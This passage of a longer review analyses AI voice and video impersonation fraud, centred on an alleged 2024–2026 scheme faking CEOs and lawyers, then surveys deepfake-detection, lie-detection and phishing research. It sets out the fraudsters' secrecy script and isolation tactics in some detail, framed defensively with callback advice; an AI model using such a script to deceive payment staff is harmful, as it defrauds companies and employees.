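On 5 November 2026, US prosecutors announced an indictment of Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, alleging a fraud whose perpetrators also supplied a false witness. The announcement is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Everything that follows about the scheme is an allegation. Police in Spain and the United Kingdom arrested the three men between June and September 2026, requests for their extradition are pending, and no court has tried them on these charges. Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges, according to Heaton's *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (2026).

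Prosecutors allege that the three men and others took about $129 million. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) dates the scheme from July 2024 to February 2026. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report, states that thousands of companies were targeted.

Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* describes the indictment in more detail. The targets were typically people in accounting who could approve a large payment. One of them, at an investment bank in New York, received an email on 8 October 2024 that seemed to come from the chief executive. The email, which arrived through an electronic signature service with a non-disclosure agreement attached, announced a deal and named an outside lawyer to ring about a "compliance call" later that day.

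The group would next try to get the employee on a phone or video call, using AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The false executive passed the employee on to the lawyer, who eventually explained where to send the money. The group generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms, often among the fifty largest in the world. An employee who looked up the name would find that the lawyer existed, but only a call to the firm's published number would have shown whether that lawyer was on the phone.

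Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that the men also used AI to look and sound like the lawyers. They may hardly have needed it, because an employee who has never spoken to the lawyer being impersonated cannot notice that the voice is wrong. A confident human actor would be enough, and a detector of synthetic speech would then find nothing.

Soall, who allegedly played mostly British lawyers, kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". According to Brinsa, one passage explains that confidentiality matters even more than usual because the company in the deal is listed on a stock exchange, and it mentions insider trading. The next part is written for a careful employee, with "XYZ" standing for the chief executive: "XYZ said you'd probably ask if anyone else had been NDA'd". The scripted answer is that nobody has yet. The boss therefore seems to have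 predicted the employee's doubt and dealt with it before the employee raises it. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) adds that the script included language meant to stop employees from discussing the matter with colleagues.

The employee in New York authorised a payment of about $2.85 million, and the bank's back office stopped it. Brinsa notes that the indictment gives no reason. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) credits the firm's operations department with stopping it at the last moment. Someone there may have found the payment odd, made a routine call to confirm the account, or been waiting for a missing form. Finding the payment odd would be a content cue and the call would be a channel check, so the case cannot be counted for either. But the people who stopped the payment had probably not spoken to the false executive or the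 false lawyer, and so could not have been persuaded by their story.

A month later, prosecutors say, a bank in Rhode Island lost $2.7 million to the same routine. The largest loss they itemise is $11.6 million, from a British financial technology company. The other victims named are two hospital systems, a mutual fund company and a pet food company. Bot Mutiny reports that the money went to accounts in nine countries, including Slovakia, Singapore and China.

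### Using secrecy to explain an odd request

The frauds against Ferrari, Arup and the American companies all relied on a secret transaction. Once the target accepts that a deal is secret, behaviour that would normally raise doubts seems reasonable. A chief executive planning a takeover might well use a private phone, bypass the usual managers, bring in unknown lawyers and need money in an unfamiliar account.

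Suppose, as an invented example, that a new phone number, an unknown lawyer and an unfamiliar account each appear in 60% of fake payment requests and 3% of genuine ones. If the three were independent, they would appear together 8,000 times as often in fake requests as in genuine ones (0.6³ divided by 0.03³). If one request in 1,000 were fake, a request with all three would have an 89% probability of being fraudulent. But a real secret takeover involves all three. If one genuine request in 1,000 concerns such a takeover, the ratio falls from 8,000 to about 210, and the probability of fraud falls to about 17%.

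The target is right to find the explanation relevant, because real takeovers of listed companies require secrecy and a firm that often buys others will see many genuine requests of this kind. The mistake is to lower the probability of fraud from 89% to roughly zero instead of to 17%. At 17%, a $20 callback is worth making for any payment above about $115.

Secrecy probably does more harm by preventing that callback. The employee at the New York bank could not consult a colleague without seeming to break a confidentiality agreement and go behind the chief executive's back. Heaton argues that the lawyer's role in the scheme was to stop anyone from checking. The employee could also take questions to the lawyer, which could feel like checking even though the false executive had supplied the lawyer.

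A genuine need for secrecy could stop the employee from discussing the deal with colleagues, but the real chief executive would already know about it, so ringing them on a number the firm already has would reveal nothing. A caller who objects to this check therefore gives the employee a much better reason for suspicion than the secrecy itself.

A 17% chance of losing $2.85 million is an expected loss of about half a million dollars for the bank. Employees may still hesitate to check, because they don't bear that loss but do risk annoying a real chief executive who has just asked for trust. Brinsa recommends that companies call back on a known number, have someone who was not on the call confirm the receiving account, and support employees who hold up a payment even if the caller turns out to be the boss. The last of these changes the employee's incentives. If the callback is compulsory, the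 employee can make it without accusing the boss of being a fake.

Cardin and Giffey were in a better position than the accountants because they had staff to help. Cardin's staff shared his suspicion during the call, and Giffey's office could ring an ambassador while she was on hers. The impostors had not isolated either politician, perhaps because staff are normally involved in a politician's video call with a foreign official. A fraudster who needs one person to send money can isolate that person by asking for secrecy.

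### What the case reports leave out

These cases became public because someone discovered the impostor, so they exclude frauds that nobody has noticed and attempts that the target ignored and forgot. Companies also have reasons not to disclose frauds, whether they lost money or narrowly avoided losing it. Lepido reports a failed attempt to impersonate Mark Read, the chief executive of the advertising group WPP, on a Teams call, but doesn't say what exposed it.

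The American indictment allows a rough estimate of how many attempts failed. The six losses that prosecutors itemise add up to $31.9 million, an average of $5.3 million each. If the other victims lost similar amounts, $129 million would mean about 24 victims. Among thousands of targeted companies, that is a success rate of around 1% or less. The itemised losses may not be typical, and "targeted" could include a company that received one email and never opened it. But the estimate suggests that the great majority of attempts failed for reasons that nobody has published. Some targets must have found the request odd, and others may have been away.

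Accounts also come from people with an interest in how the story is told. An official who spent 15 minutes talking to an impostor looks better if the fake was technically perfect, and better still if their own judgment exposed it. Prosecutors choose the details that support their charges. Once people know a call was fake, they may remember doubts they barely felt at the time. A strange question is also easier to describe to a reporter than a vague unease about a voice. All of this favours stories in which a strange question exposes a flawless imitation.

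Accounts can differ in small details even when a document exists. Brinsa quotes the opening email to the New York bank as "We need to loop you into a deal", and Edelson quotes it as "We need to bring you into a deal". That difference is unimportant, but it matters whether a report preserves the exact wording of a request when that wording is the evidence for a content cue, as with the missile question to Cardin.

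It is also hard to tell which cue raised suspicion when several appear together. The Ferrari executive faced an unknown number, a new picture, a strange currency-hedge transaction and a faintly mechanical voice. He might have asked about the book even if the voice had sounded normal or the caller had not mentioned the hedge. One case cannot settle this, and more cases like it would not help much, because impostors who use a secret deal also tend to use a new number and an unknown lawyer.

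The role of AI is also often uncertain. It is only suspected in the Cardin and Wiles cases and is disputed in the Klitschko case. Prosecutors allege it in the American case, but Bot Mutiny notes that their release does not identify the tools or explain how the imitation worked. Without those details, it is impossible to judge whether a detector would have caught the calls.

In these reports, the caller's words gave targets better clues than the sound and picture did. Cardin and Giffey became suspicious of what the caller said while the imitation still seemed right to them, and none of the successful exposures began with a flaw that someone clearly saw or heard. The reports don't show whether forensic software would have done better than the targets' eyes and ears.

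In the table, "none reported" means only that the accounts mention no such cue, and the two American bank cases are allegations.

| Case | Content cues | Signal cues | Channel cues and checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari, July 2024 | Currency hedge for a secret deal; no answer to the book question | Slight mechanical intonation | Unknown number, new profile picture | Caught during the call |
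| Cardin, September 2024 | Blunt missile question; questions about the US election | None reported | State Department check after the call | Caught during the call |
| Berlin, June 2022 | Return of refugees, support for a pride parade, or both | None reported | Ambassador's check during a break | Caught after at least 15 minutes |
| Madrid and Budapest, 2022 | Provocative questions (Budapest) | None reported | Spoofed email addresses, apparently unnoticed | Mayors ended the calls |
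| Vienna, June 2022 | Possibly the return of refugees | None reported | None reported | Mayor announced the call as genuine |
| Wiles, May 2025 | Questions she could have answered; request for cash | Possibly the voice | Not her number | Some recipients fooled at first |
| Arup, early 2024 | Email about a secret transaction | None reported | None reported | About $25 million lost |
| New York bank, October 2024 | Secret deal, unknown lawyer | None reported | Back office stopped the payment, reason unknown | $2.85 million saved |
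| Rhode Island bank, November 2024 | Same routine | None reported | None reported | $2.7 million lost |

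## Experiments on political deepfakes: do people notice out-of-character statements?

Experiments can measure hit rates and false-alarm rates, which reports of real frauds lack. Most deepfake experiments use politicians because viewers have some idea of what a famous politician would say. An out-of-character speech is the closest laboratory equivalent to Martin calling his own data rules a nuisance.

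### Judging a speech from its transcript

*Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants, the last in December 2023. The researchers began with 32 short speeches attributed to Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them genuine. For each fake, they wrote a script, a professional impressionist read it aloud, and software matched the lips in real footage to the new words. Participants got each speech as a transcript, audio, silent video or video with sound, so the words stayed the same while the amount of recording varied.

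In the first experiment, 501 Americans knew that half the presidential speeches were fake and learned the right answer after each one. They judged 57% of transcripts correctly, 64% of silent videos, 81% of audio clips and 86% of videos with sound. Guessing would give 50%, so the words alone helped only a little. Another 41,313 people found the same test online and took it unpaid. They got 43% of transcripts right, which is worse than guessing, and 83% of videos with sound. About three quarters of them lived outside the United States, so they may have known less about what each president would say.

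These averages cover large differences between speeches. In the third experiment, which used improved fakes, accuracy on individual transcripts ranged from 32% to 85%. On the hardest transcripts, the words misled most readers.

The researchers deliberately made the task difficult. They took fake statements from pundits and fact-checking sites, choosing ones that resembled each president's style, and sometimes presented a president's past view as his current one. They also included equal numbers of speeches that fit the speaker's known views and speeches that clashed with them. If the numbers were also equal within the genuine speeches and within the fake ones, an out-of-character position was about as likely in a genuine speech as in a fake (a likelihood ratio of about 1), and relying on it would be no better than guessing. The clashes were also mild. When 84 other people rated how well each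 transcript matched the president's views, the ratings for the two groups of speeches differed by less than half a standard deviation.

The 57% therefore measures how well people can judge a speech by its words when the researchers have made the most obvious content cue useless. A 21-second speech also offers fewer cues than Ana's call, because the president asks the listener for nothing and shows no private knowledge that the listener could check.

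### Suspicion when nobody asks about fakes

In their fifth experiment, Groh and colleagues asked 200 Americans only what came to mind after each item. Three of the researchers read the answers and marked those that expressed suspicion. The table compares the results with those of the third experiment, which asked people outright whether each speech was fake. The third experiment's figures are derived from its regression estimates for the group in which one speech in five was fake.

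| Medium | Asked: fakes called fake | Asked: genuine called fake | Likelihood ratio | Not asked: fakes suspected | Not asked: genuine suspected | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 54% | 38% | 1.4 | 7.3% | 4.8% | 1.5 |
| Audio | 69% | 34% | 2.0 | 13.0% | 8.6% | 1.5 |
| Video with sound | 81% | 27% | 3.1 | 32.4% | 6.0% | 5.4 |

With about 250 answers in each group, the gap between fake and genuine transcripts is about six answers, which could easily be chance. The gap for audio is only slightly more reliable. Only video with sound clearly made people more suspicious of fakes, and even then two thirds of the fakes drew no suspicion. This fits truth-default theory, which predicts that people rarely consider deception unless something prompts them. A direct question made people consider it, but also led them to reject a quarter to a third or more of the genuine speeches.

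The exact rates depend on who read the answers. One of the three researchers found suspicion in 22% of them and the other two in 11%. The three agreed least about answers to transcripts. Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each item, which is probably longer than most people spend on a clip in a social media feed.

Half the participants saw an obviously manipulated video before the speeches, and the others saw it afterwards. Seeing it first raised suspicion of fake speeches by 7.4 percentage points and of genuine ones by 6.3, so it hardly improved people's ability to tell them apart.

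### Same footage, less plausible words

A more direct test of content cues varies how plausible the words are while keeping the footage the same. Hameleers and colleagues did this with Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In their plausible deepfake, she calls for Democrats and Republicans to come closer together, as she had in real life. In the two implausible ones, she attacks her own party or praises the Republicans. In July 2022, 601 Americans each watched one of these deepfakes or a genuine video, then wrote down their thoughts in response to a question that did not mention authenticity.

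The plausible fake convinced 69.6% of its viewers, and the implausible ones convinced 38.5%. Implausible words made suspicion three and a half times as common, raising the share of viewers who doubted the video or called it fake from 11.1% to 39.2%. The remaining viewers wrote about something else, such as their dislike of Pelosi. Some viewers who accepted the implausible fakes may not have taken in what Pelosi said, since about a quarter of each group later failed to identify the video's message.

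The reasons viewers gave are harder to interpret. They cited a mismatch with Pelosi's real views in 47.1% of cases for the implausible fakes and 5.8% for the plausible one. They cited apparent signs of manipulation in 41.8% and 15.6% of cases, respectively. It is unclear what these are percentages of. If they refer to all viewers, more people called the plausible video artificial (15.6%) than doubted its authenticity (11.1%). That is possible only if some noticed something artificial and accepted the video anyway.

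The paper introduces the figures as reasons for doubt, so they may refer only to viewers who expressed doubt. If so, about 2% of all viewers (two or three people) found the plausible fake artificial, compared with 16% for the implausible ones. Either way, implausible words led to more complaints about the recording, but the increase could be less than threefold or more than ninefold. Each deepfake needed its own synthetic speech and mouth movements, so the actual flaws may have differed a little, although viewers rated the videos as similar in quality.

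Many viewers of the plausible fake sensed that something was off but attributed it to Pelosi herself. They thought she was reading a script, did not mean what she said or was speaking under duress. People can explain any out-of-character statement this way. Ana might similarly decide that Martin is under stress and send the forms.

Two other experiments also found that people use content to spot fakes. In the Netherlands, the same researchers gave 829 people a politician's speech as text or video, either genuine or altered to include a radical right-wing message. According to *They would never say anything like this!* (2024), participants struggled to tell the deepfake from a related genuine video, and their doubts came more often from unrealistic content than from technical glitches.

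Appel and Prietzel, in *The detection of political deepfakes* (2022), showed 199 Germans a deepfake in which Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, endorses his opponent, Jeremy Corbyn, for the job. Without prompting, 82 of them (41%) suspected a fake. Of these, 30 mentioned what Johnson said, 21 mentioned technical flaws and 20 mentioned both. Most viewers expressed no suspicion, even though a party leader is very unlikely to endorse an opponent before an election.

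A milder statement attracts even less suspicion. The University of Amsterdam (2020) reports that most of 287 viewers found a short, imperfect deepfake of a Dutch politician credible. In the clip, as Appel and Prietzel describe it, he jokes that people should not crucify him for what he has said. The joke was awkward for a conservative politician with Christian supporters, but real politicians do make jokes in poor taste.

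### Why suspicion can be common and still a poor guide

Groh and colleagues found that people could barely tell genuine speeches from fakes by the words, while Hameleers and colleagues found that the words strongly affected how suspicious people were. These results are compatible, because suspicion helps people identify fakes only if fakes contain implausible statements more often than genuine speeches do.

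Suppose that viewers doubt 39% of implausible statements and 11% of plausible ones, as in the Pelosi experiment, and that they do so whether or not the speech is genuine. The usefulness of their doubts then depends on who says implausible things:

| Fakes that are implausible | Genuine speeches that are implausible | Fakes doubted | Genuine speeches doubted | Likelihood ratio of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
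| 100% | 0% | 39% | 11% | 3.5 |
| 60% | 1% | 28% | 11% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1% | 14% | 11% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.0 |

The bottom row resembles the balanced set of presidential speeches, where the same viewers would seem unable to use content at all. The second row has the same frequencies as the odd feature in the earlier payment example, which had a likelihood ratio of 60. But a viewer's doubt has a ratio of only 2.5, because viewers miss most implausible statements and sometimes doubt ordinary ones. A fixed rule triggered by the feature itself, such as calling back about every change of bank account, would keep the ratio of 60.

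In the third row, a more careful forger makes only 10% of fakes implausible, and viewers' doubt becomes almost useless for telling fakes from genuine videos. An experiment could test these calculations by showing viewers genuine speeches that are as surprising as the fake Pelosi speech. Hameleers and colleagues included a genuine video but did not vary how plausible it was, so we can't tell from their results how often a real but surprising speech would arouse suspicion.

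### Cloned voices

Participants were 81% accurate on audio in the first experiment, but its fakes used human impressionists, who did not sound exactly like the presidents. In 2023, Groh and colleagues made new fakes with commercial text-to-speech software from ElevenLabs, which copied each president's voice and tone from one to five minutes of speech. In their second experiment, 302 people recognised 83% of fake videos with an actor's voice but 72% of those with a cloned voice. Accuracy on audio alone fell to 65% in the third experiment, whose fakes all used cloned voices. Participants in that experiment also got no feedback and did not know how many speeches were fake, which may account for part of the drop.

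Voice cloning has improved since 2023, so 65% is probably too high for current clones. The low accuracy on transcripts is less likely to be outdated because it does not depend on the voice. It is also unclear how these results apply to Ana. She knows Martin's voice much better than most Americans know Biden's, but she hears it over a phone line while doing something else, and she has no reason to compare it with a recording.

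The fourth experiment tested whether genuine footage makes a false voice more convincing. Impressionists repeated the exact words of real speeches, and the researchers aligned the new sound with the original footage. People who only heard the sound recognised the impressionist about 85% of the time, but those who also saw the footage did so only about 75% of the time, even though the footage contained no evidence that the voice was genuine. The Arup employee may have made a similar mistake when a familiar face on a video call removed the doubts that an email had raised.

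### AI-written answers that seem more authentic than real ones

People wrote the scripts in these experiments, but an impostor can now use a language model instead. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) collected 520 answers from *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which politicians and other public figures respond to an audience. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answer the same questions in the role of each speaker. The only information they gave it about each speaker was the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article.

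In June 2024, 948 British adults judged the answers without knowing that AI had written some of them. They rated the AI's answers as more likely than the real ones to have come from the named speaker. The difference was large for people who saw one answer at a time and small for those who compared the two versions side by side.

The researchers also deliberately attributed some real answers to the wrong person. Readers rated these as clearly less authentic, so they were paying attention to whether the words fitted the speaker. The AI's answers fitted their expectations better than the speakers' real answers did.

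One likely reason is that the AI worked from a short biography and produced roughly what a reader of that biography would expect, while real people are less typical. Guests on live television also digress and avoid questions. The researchers examined 50 pairs of answers that readers had judged to differ in content. In 14 of them only the AI answered the question, and in two only the real speaker did. The AI also used a more varied vocabulary and far fewer phrases such as "I think", but this did not make its answers seem less authentic.

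In 13 of the 50 pairs, the AI took a notably different position from the real speaker. Herbold and colleagues estimate from this that about 13% of all the AI's answers differed in this way. The authenticity ratings had little relation to how closely an answer matched what the speaker had really said. People can evidently mistake a position for a speaker's own if it is the kind of thing the speaker might say.

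The comparison favours the AI somewhat, because transcribed live speech reads worse than prose. The researchers also did not assign the model a position, whereas an impostor needs the fake to express a particular one, just as a fraudster needs it to make a particular request. But GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and a current one given a few of the target's speeches would probably be more convincing. The results looked similar among readers who said they knew the speaker well, although there were too few of them to be sure.

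That familiarity came from television and newspapers. Ana has worked with Martin for ten years, so she knows details about him that no public biography contains. An email that sounded like a typical managing director might not sound like Martin.

### Fakes that do harm without being believed

Recognising a fake request protects Ana's firm because she then doesn't send the tax forms, but recognising a deepfake may not protect a politician's reputation. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) examines deepfakes of Pelosi and of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch Christian Democrat. They show Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol and Buma verbally attacking immigrants. More than 3,000 adults in the two countries took part over a week in 2021.

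In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), participants found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine videos but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. The effect was strongest among people who had supported the politicians, since those who already disliked them had little room to lower their opinion. Correcting the false claims straight after the video further reduced belief in it but did not repair the politician's reputation. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

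Average belief can mislead because a video that most viewers disbelieve may still convince a minority, who could account for some of the harm. But if belief explained all of the harm, the corrections should have reduced it as well.

*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants found a plausible deepfake of a Democratic politician substantially more credible than implausible ones, but the implausible ones did more harm to the politician's standing. A forger who wants to damage a reputation therefore has a reason to use the statements that viewers are most likely to doubt, while a fraudster who wants a payment has a reason to keep the request as ordinary as possible.

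False claims can also do harm without a fake recording. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, describes an Irish experiment in which deepfakes made by an undergraduate reduced people's willingness to vote for the politicians shown, but not consistently more than the same claims in plain text. *Deepfakes Fool Voters*, which summarises experiments with 5,750 Americans, similarly concludes that fake videos of officials deceived people no more than fake headlines or audio.

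### Genuine statements that people take for fakes

In the second experiment by Groh and colleagues, the genuine video that people most often misjudged shows Barack Obama talking to Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, in 2012. Obama did not realise a microphone was on, and said that he would have more flexibility after his election. The fake that misled the most people has Trump, in a cloned voice, declaring his phenomenal respect for women, and he has said similar things many times.

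People who judge by content would likely make both mistakes, since the genuine remark was surprising and the fake one was familiar. But the words may not have caused them, because participants watched the full videos, and an overheard conversation also looks and sounds different from a prepared speech.

The third experiment shows that people do not automatically adjust to how common fakes are. The researchers made 20% of the speeches fake for one group and 80% for the other, without telling either group the proportion. The group that saw more fakes was slightly less inclined to call a speech fake. It was right about 7 percentage points more often on genuine speeches and about 6 points less often on fakes. The researchers suggest that people do not expect such a high share of fakes. Someone who has already called a dozen speeches fake may hesitate to call another one fake.

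Outside the laboratory, false alarms would greatly outnumber correct ones. People who were looking for fakes caught 81% of the fake videos with sound and wrongly called 27% of the genuine ones fake. If one video in 1,000 were fake, only about one in 330 of the videos they called fake would be fake.

Politicians can take advantage of such mistakes by dismissing a genuine recording as a deepfake. Researchers call the benefit they gain the liar's dividend. Holistic News' *Even a Real Recording Can Be Called a Deepfake. Infocalypse Is Coming* describes an experiment from Würzburg on a politician's response to a genuine, damaging video. One group of participants learned that he had apologised, and the other that he had claimed the video was a deepfake. The second group rated him as more competent, more credible and a better leader, and was more likely to think that someone had manipulated the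 video.

The higher ratings alone would be weak evidence for a liar's dividend, because an apology also confirms that the politician did something wrong, and a simple denial might have worked just as well. The effect on beliefs about the video is stronger evidence, because the accusation made some people doubt a genuine recording.

The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians gain support by falsely calling a true story misinformation. Participants read about real scandals and hypothetical responses from the politicians involved. Claiming that the story was false or fake won back more support than apologising or staying silent. The claim worked against written reports but had little effect when people saw video of the scandal. The Würzburg result suggests that such claims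 can sometimes work against video too. Better fakes could make them more effective, because the excuse becomes more believable as viewers learn how easily video can be faked.

Content cues make it even easier to deny genuine remarks. The more a remark shocks people who thought they knew the speaker, the more readily they may believe a denial. An employee who is sure that her boss would never approve a reckless payment might believe him when he blames a voice clone for an instruction he really gave. Calling him back to confirm the payment at the time would protect her against this too, especially if she kept a record of the call.

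### Partisan bias

People might also call a video fake because they dislike what it shows about their own side. Groh and colleagues summarise earlier research on news headlines, which found that people were more likely to believe headlines that suited their politics, but were also better at telling true from false among those headlines. Partisans can therefore be too willing to believe such headlines and still be relatively good at judging them, perhaps because they know the subject better.

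There is less evidence about partisan bias in judging deepfakes. Groh and colleagues planned to test for it in their first experiment but decided the design was unsuitable. In the Pelosi experiment, Hameleers and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in recognising the deepfakes. Participants rejected a video because they disliked or disagreed with Pelosi in only 4.1% of all responses, while they gave reasons to do with its accuracy or authenticity in 36.2%.

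The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large partisan difference. The fakes may also have affected partisans in two opposing ways. A Republican might enjoy seeing Pelosi attack the Democrats and want the video to be real, but would also know she was very unlikely to do it. In Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's experiments, false claims of misinformation helped politicians with both supporters and opponents, so party loyalty can't be the only reason people accept such claims.

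## What lie-detection and phishing research shows about odd requests

In Martin's call, Ana is asked for sixty tax forms, whereas someone watching a politician's speech isn't asked for anything. Two older lines of research come closer to her situation. Psychologists have spent decades comparing liars' behavior with what they say, and security researchers have sent employees fake requests to see who complies.

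An impostor is one kind of liar, so findings about lies should partly apply. But most lie-detection experiments test whether people can tell if a speaker is being truthful, when the speaker's identity is not in doubt. Demeanour, the overall impression of confidence, nervousness or friendliness a speaker gives, also differs from the traces that forensic analysts look for in the signal. A criminal's nervousness might be audible through voice conversion, but not through text-to-speech.

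### Judging liars by their demeanour

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

The judges called 47% of lies and 39% of truths lies, so their suspicion has a likelihood ratio of 47/39, or 1.2. If one payment request in 1,000 is fake, suspicion this weak raises the probability of fraud from 0.10% to 0.12%. In many of these studies, the judges could hear the words as well as see the speaker, but they seldom knew anything they could use to check what was said.

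In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine attributes the 54% to a small number of very bad liars who usually give themselves away. Most other people lie fairly well, and how honest they seem has little to do with whether they are honest. For example, an honest autistic person may seem deceptive, while a confident extrovert may get away with a lie.

Judges also tend to believe people, so their accuracy depends on how many of the statements are true. Levine and Hee Sun Park proposed calculating overall accuracy as the accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus the accuracy on lies times the share of lies. With Bond and DePaulo's figures, overall accuracy is 54% when half the statements are lies and almost 61% when one in 1,000 is, although judges miss 53% of the lies in both cases.

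### Giving judges something to check

Much of the research on content uses filmed interviews about cheating from Levine's laboratory. A student plays a trivia game for cash with a partner who secretly works for the researchers. The experimenter leaves the room, giving the student a chance to look at the answers, and an interviewer later asks what happened. The researchers know who cheated, and the cheaters have a reason to lie. The National Communication Association's *To Catch a Liar* (2009) reports that the laboratory made almost 300 such tapes.

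Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw published *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy* in 2010, and Levine lists it among the studies that used these tapes. They gave some judges background knowledge about the situation and gave others none. For instance, a judge who knows that hardly anyone could answer a particular question has reason to doubt a student who says he just knew it. Accuracy averaged 75% with background knowledge and 57% without it, where chance would give 50%.

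Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010) quotes the researchers' conclusion about ten studies. In nine of them, only the background information varied, so differences in the speakers' demeanour can't explain the improvement in lie detection. Reid, which teaches interrogation, presents this as support for its method of reading behaviour in context. But the experiments tested the effect of knowing the context, and the judges could benefit from that without reading behaviour at all.

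The researchers chose background facts they expected to be useful. Ana has no such help and must remember during the call that Martin is chairing a meeting upstairs. The 75% is therefore better evidence of how well people can use a relevant fact than of how often they will have one.

General familiarity can also help. Social Science Space's *putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) describes a 2001 study in which students judged interviews with near-chance accuracy, but reached 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campuses. This is closer to Ana's position, since she has learned many things in ten years at the firm that nobody selected for catching impostors.

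Background knowledge can also make people too suspicious. *Beyond 50%* (O'Connor, Lyon and colleagues, 2024) reports that adults judged children's reports more accurately when they knew about the event and how someone might have coached the child. But specific details of the coaching biased them towards judging reports to be lies. In a second study with 100 participants, simplified information removed this bias, and accuracy fell only slightly. A firm that teaches employees the exact script of one fraud might similarly cause false alarms when a genuine request resembles it.

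### How people discover lies in daily life

Park, Levine and colleagues asked people in 2002 to recall a lie they had discovered and to explain how they found out. Buckley and Fränz (2016), in *Deception Detection*, give the results for 194 lies, along with their own results from military officers of various countries who were studying in California:

| How the lie came to light | Park and colleagues (194 lies) | Buckley and Fränz (29 lies) |
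|---|---|---|
| Information from someone else | 32.0% | 31.0% |
| Several methods together | 30.9% | 13.8% |
| Physical evidence | 18.0% | 20.7% |
| Confession of any kind | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| The liar's behaviour at the time, verbal or nonverbal | 2.1% | 17.2% |
| Conflict with what the listener already knew | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| Other | 1.0% | 6.9% |

Very few people in the first group relied on behaviour alone. A larger share of the officers did (17.2%), but that was only five of 29, and just over half of the officers in the project answered these questions.

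Content cues also do poorly in the table. In the larger group, people discovered lies by noticing a conflict with existing knowledge as rarely as by reading behaviour, although some of the cases in the "several methods" row may have begun that way. The most common single method was information from a third person, which resembles a channel check more than a content cue. Such information can also arrive too late. A lie about a colleague's marriage can be discovered months later with little harm done, but by then Ana's firm would already have lost the tax forms.

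Like the fraud reports, these answers cover only deceptions that someone discovered, so they don't show how many lies a careful listener could have caught by thinking about the content.

### Why people notice odd emails without suspecting fraud

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get someone to click a link, reveal a password or take some other harmful action. For *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Wash (2020) interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had caught in their own inboxes, and found that the experts went through three stages.

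In the first stage, an expert reads the email like any other, trying to understand what it means and how it relates to the rest of their life. Small things seem off, and as they accumulate, the expert starts to want another explanation. Then something, usually a link with a request to act on it, makes the expert suspect phishing. In the second stage, the expert looks for technical details that can show whether the email is phishing, such as where a link really leads. In the third, the expert deletes or reports the email.

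So noticing that a request is odd and suspecting fraud are separate steps, as truth-default theory would predict. Ana might notice at once that Martin has never asked for tax forms, but spend the rest of the call wondering what the auditors want without questioning whether the caller is Martin.

Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021), in *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, surveyed 297 Americans without technical expertise and found much the same process. These people also had information that neither a filter nor an IT department would have, such as whether they were expecting the email and what similar emails usually ask for. According to Route Fifty's *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (2021), almost everyone noticed several problems with the fake email. Once they thought of phishing, they investigated well, mostly by contacting the sender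 or asking someone else instead of examining technical details.

People often receive strange but legitimate emails, so the difficult part was thinking of phishing at all. This suggests that giving people a reason to connect an oddity with fraud would help more than training them to notice more oddities.

Both studies asked about emails that people had recognised as suspicious. Wash and colleagues excluded another 315 people who otherwise qualified for the survey but could not remember receiving such an email. Some of them may have received phishing emails and taken them for genuine. Interviews and surveys like these can show the order in which thoughts occur, at least as people remember it, but they can't measure how often people fail to recognise a phishing email.

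### Requests that fit the job

A fraudster can avoid making an odd request by choosing one that fits the target's normal work. NIST (2023) accounts for this in the Phish Scale, which rates how hard a simulated phishing email is for people to detect. Companies send such emails to test and train their employees.

The person applying the scale counts the visible cues in the email, such as spelling mistakes or an odd sender address, and separately rates its premise alignment. This is how well the email's story fits the recipient's work and circumstances. The rating goes up if the email:

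- imitates a real workplace process
- is relevant to the recipient's job
- fits with other events, inside or outside the workplace
- makes the recipient worry about the consequences of not clicking

Premise alignment goes down if the recipient has had training or warnings about that kind of email. An email with few visible cues and high premise alignment is the hardest to detect.

Premise alignment, or how well a phishing email fits the recipient's work, is roughly the opposite of oddness. An email about an unpaid invoice is routine for a clerk who pays suppliers but strange for a nurse. A low click rate may therefore mean that employees are careful or that the email did not fit their work. A NIST presentation on the Phish Scale shows click rates ranging from 3.2% to 49.3%, which would be hard to interpret without knowing what the emails said.

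The largest differences in a recent field trial were also between emails. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed simulated phishing emails that UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. Each month for eight months, every employee received one email from a set of ten, and clicking its link counted as a failure.

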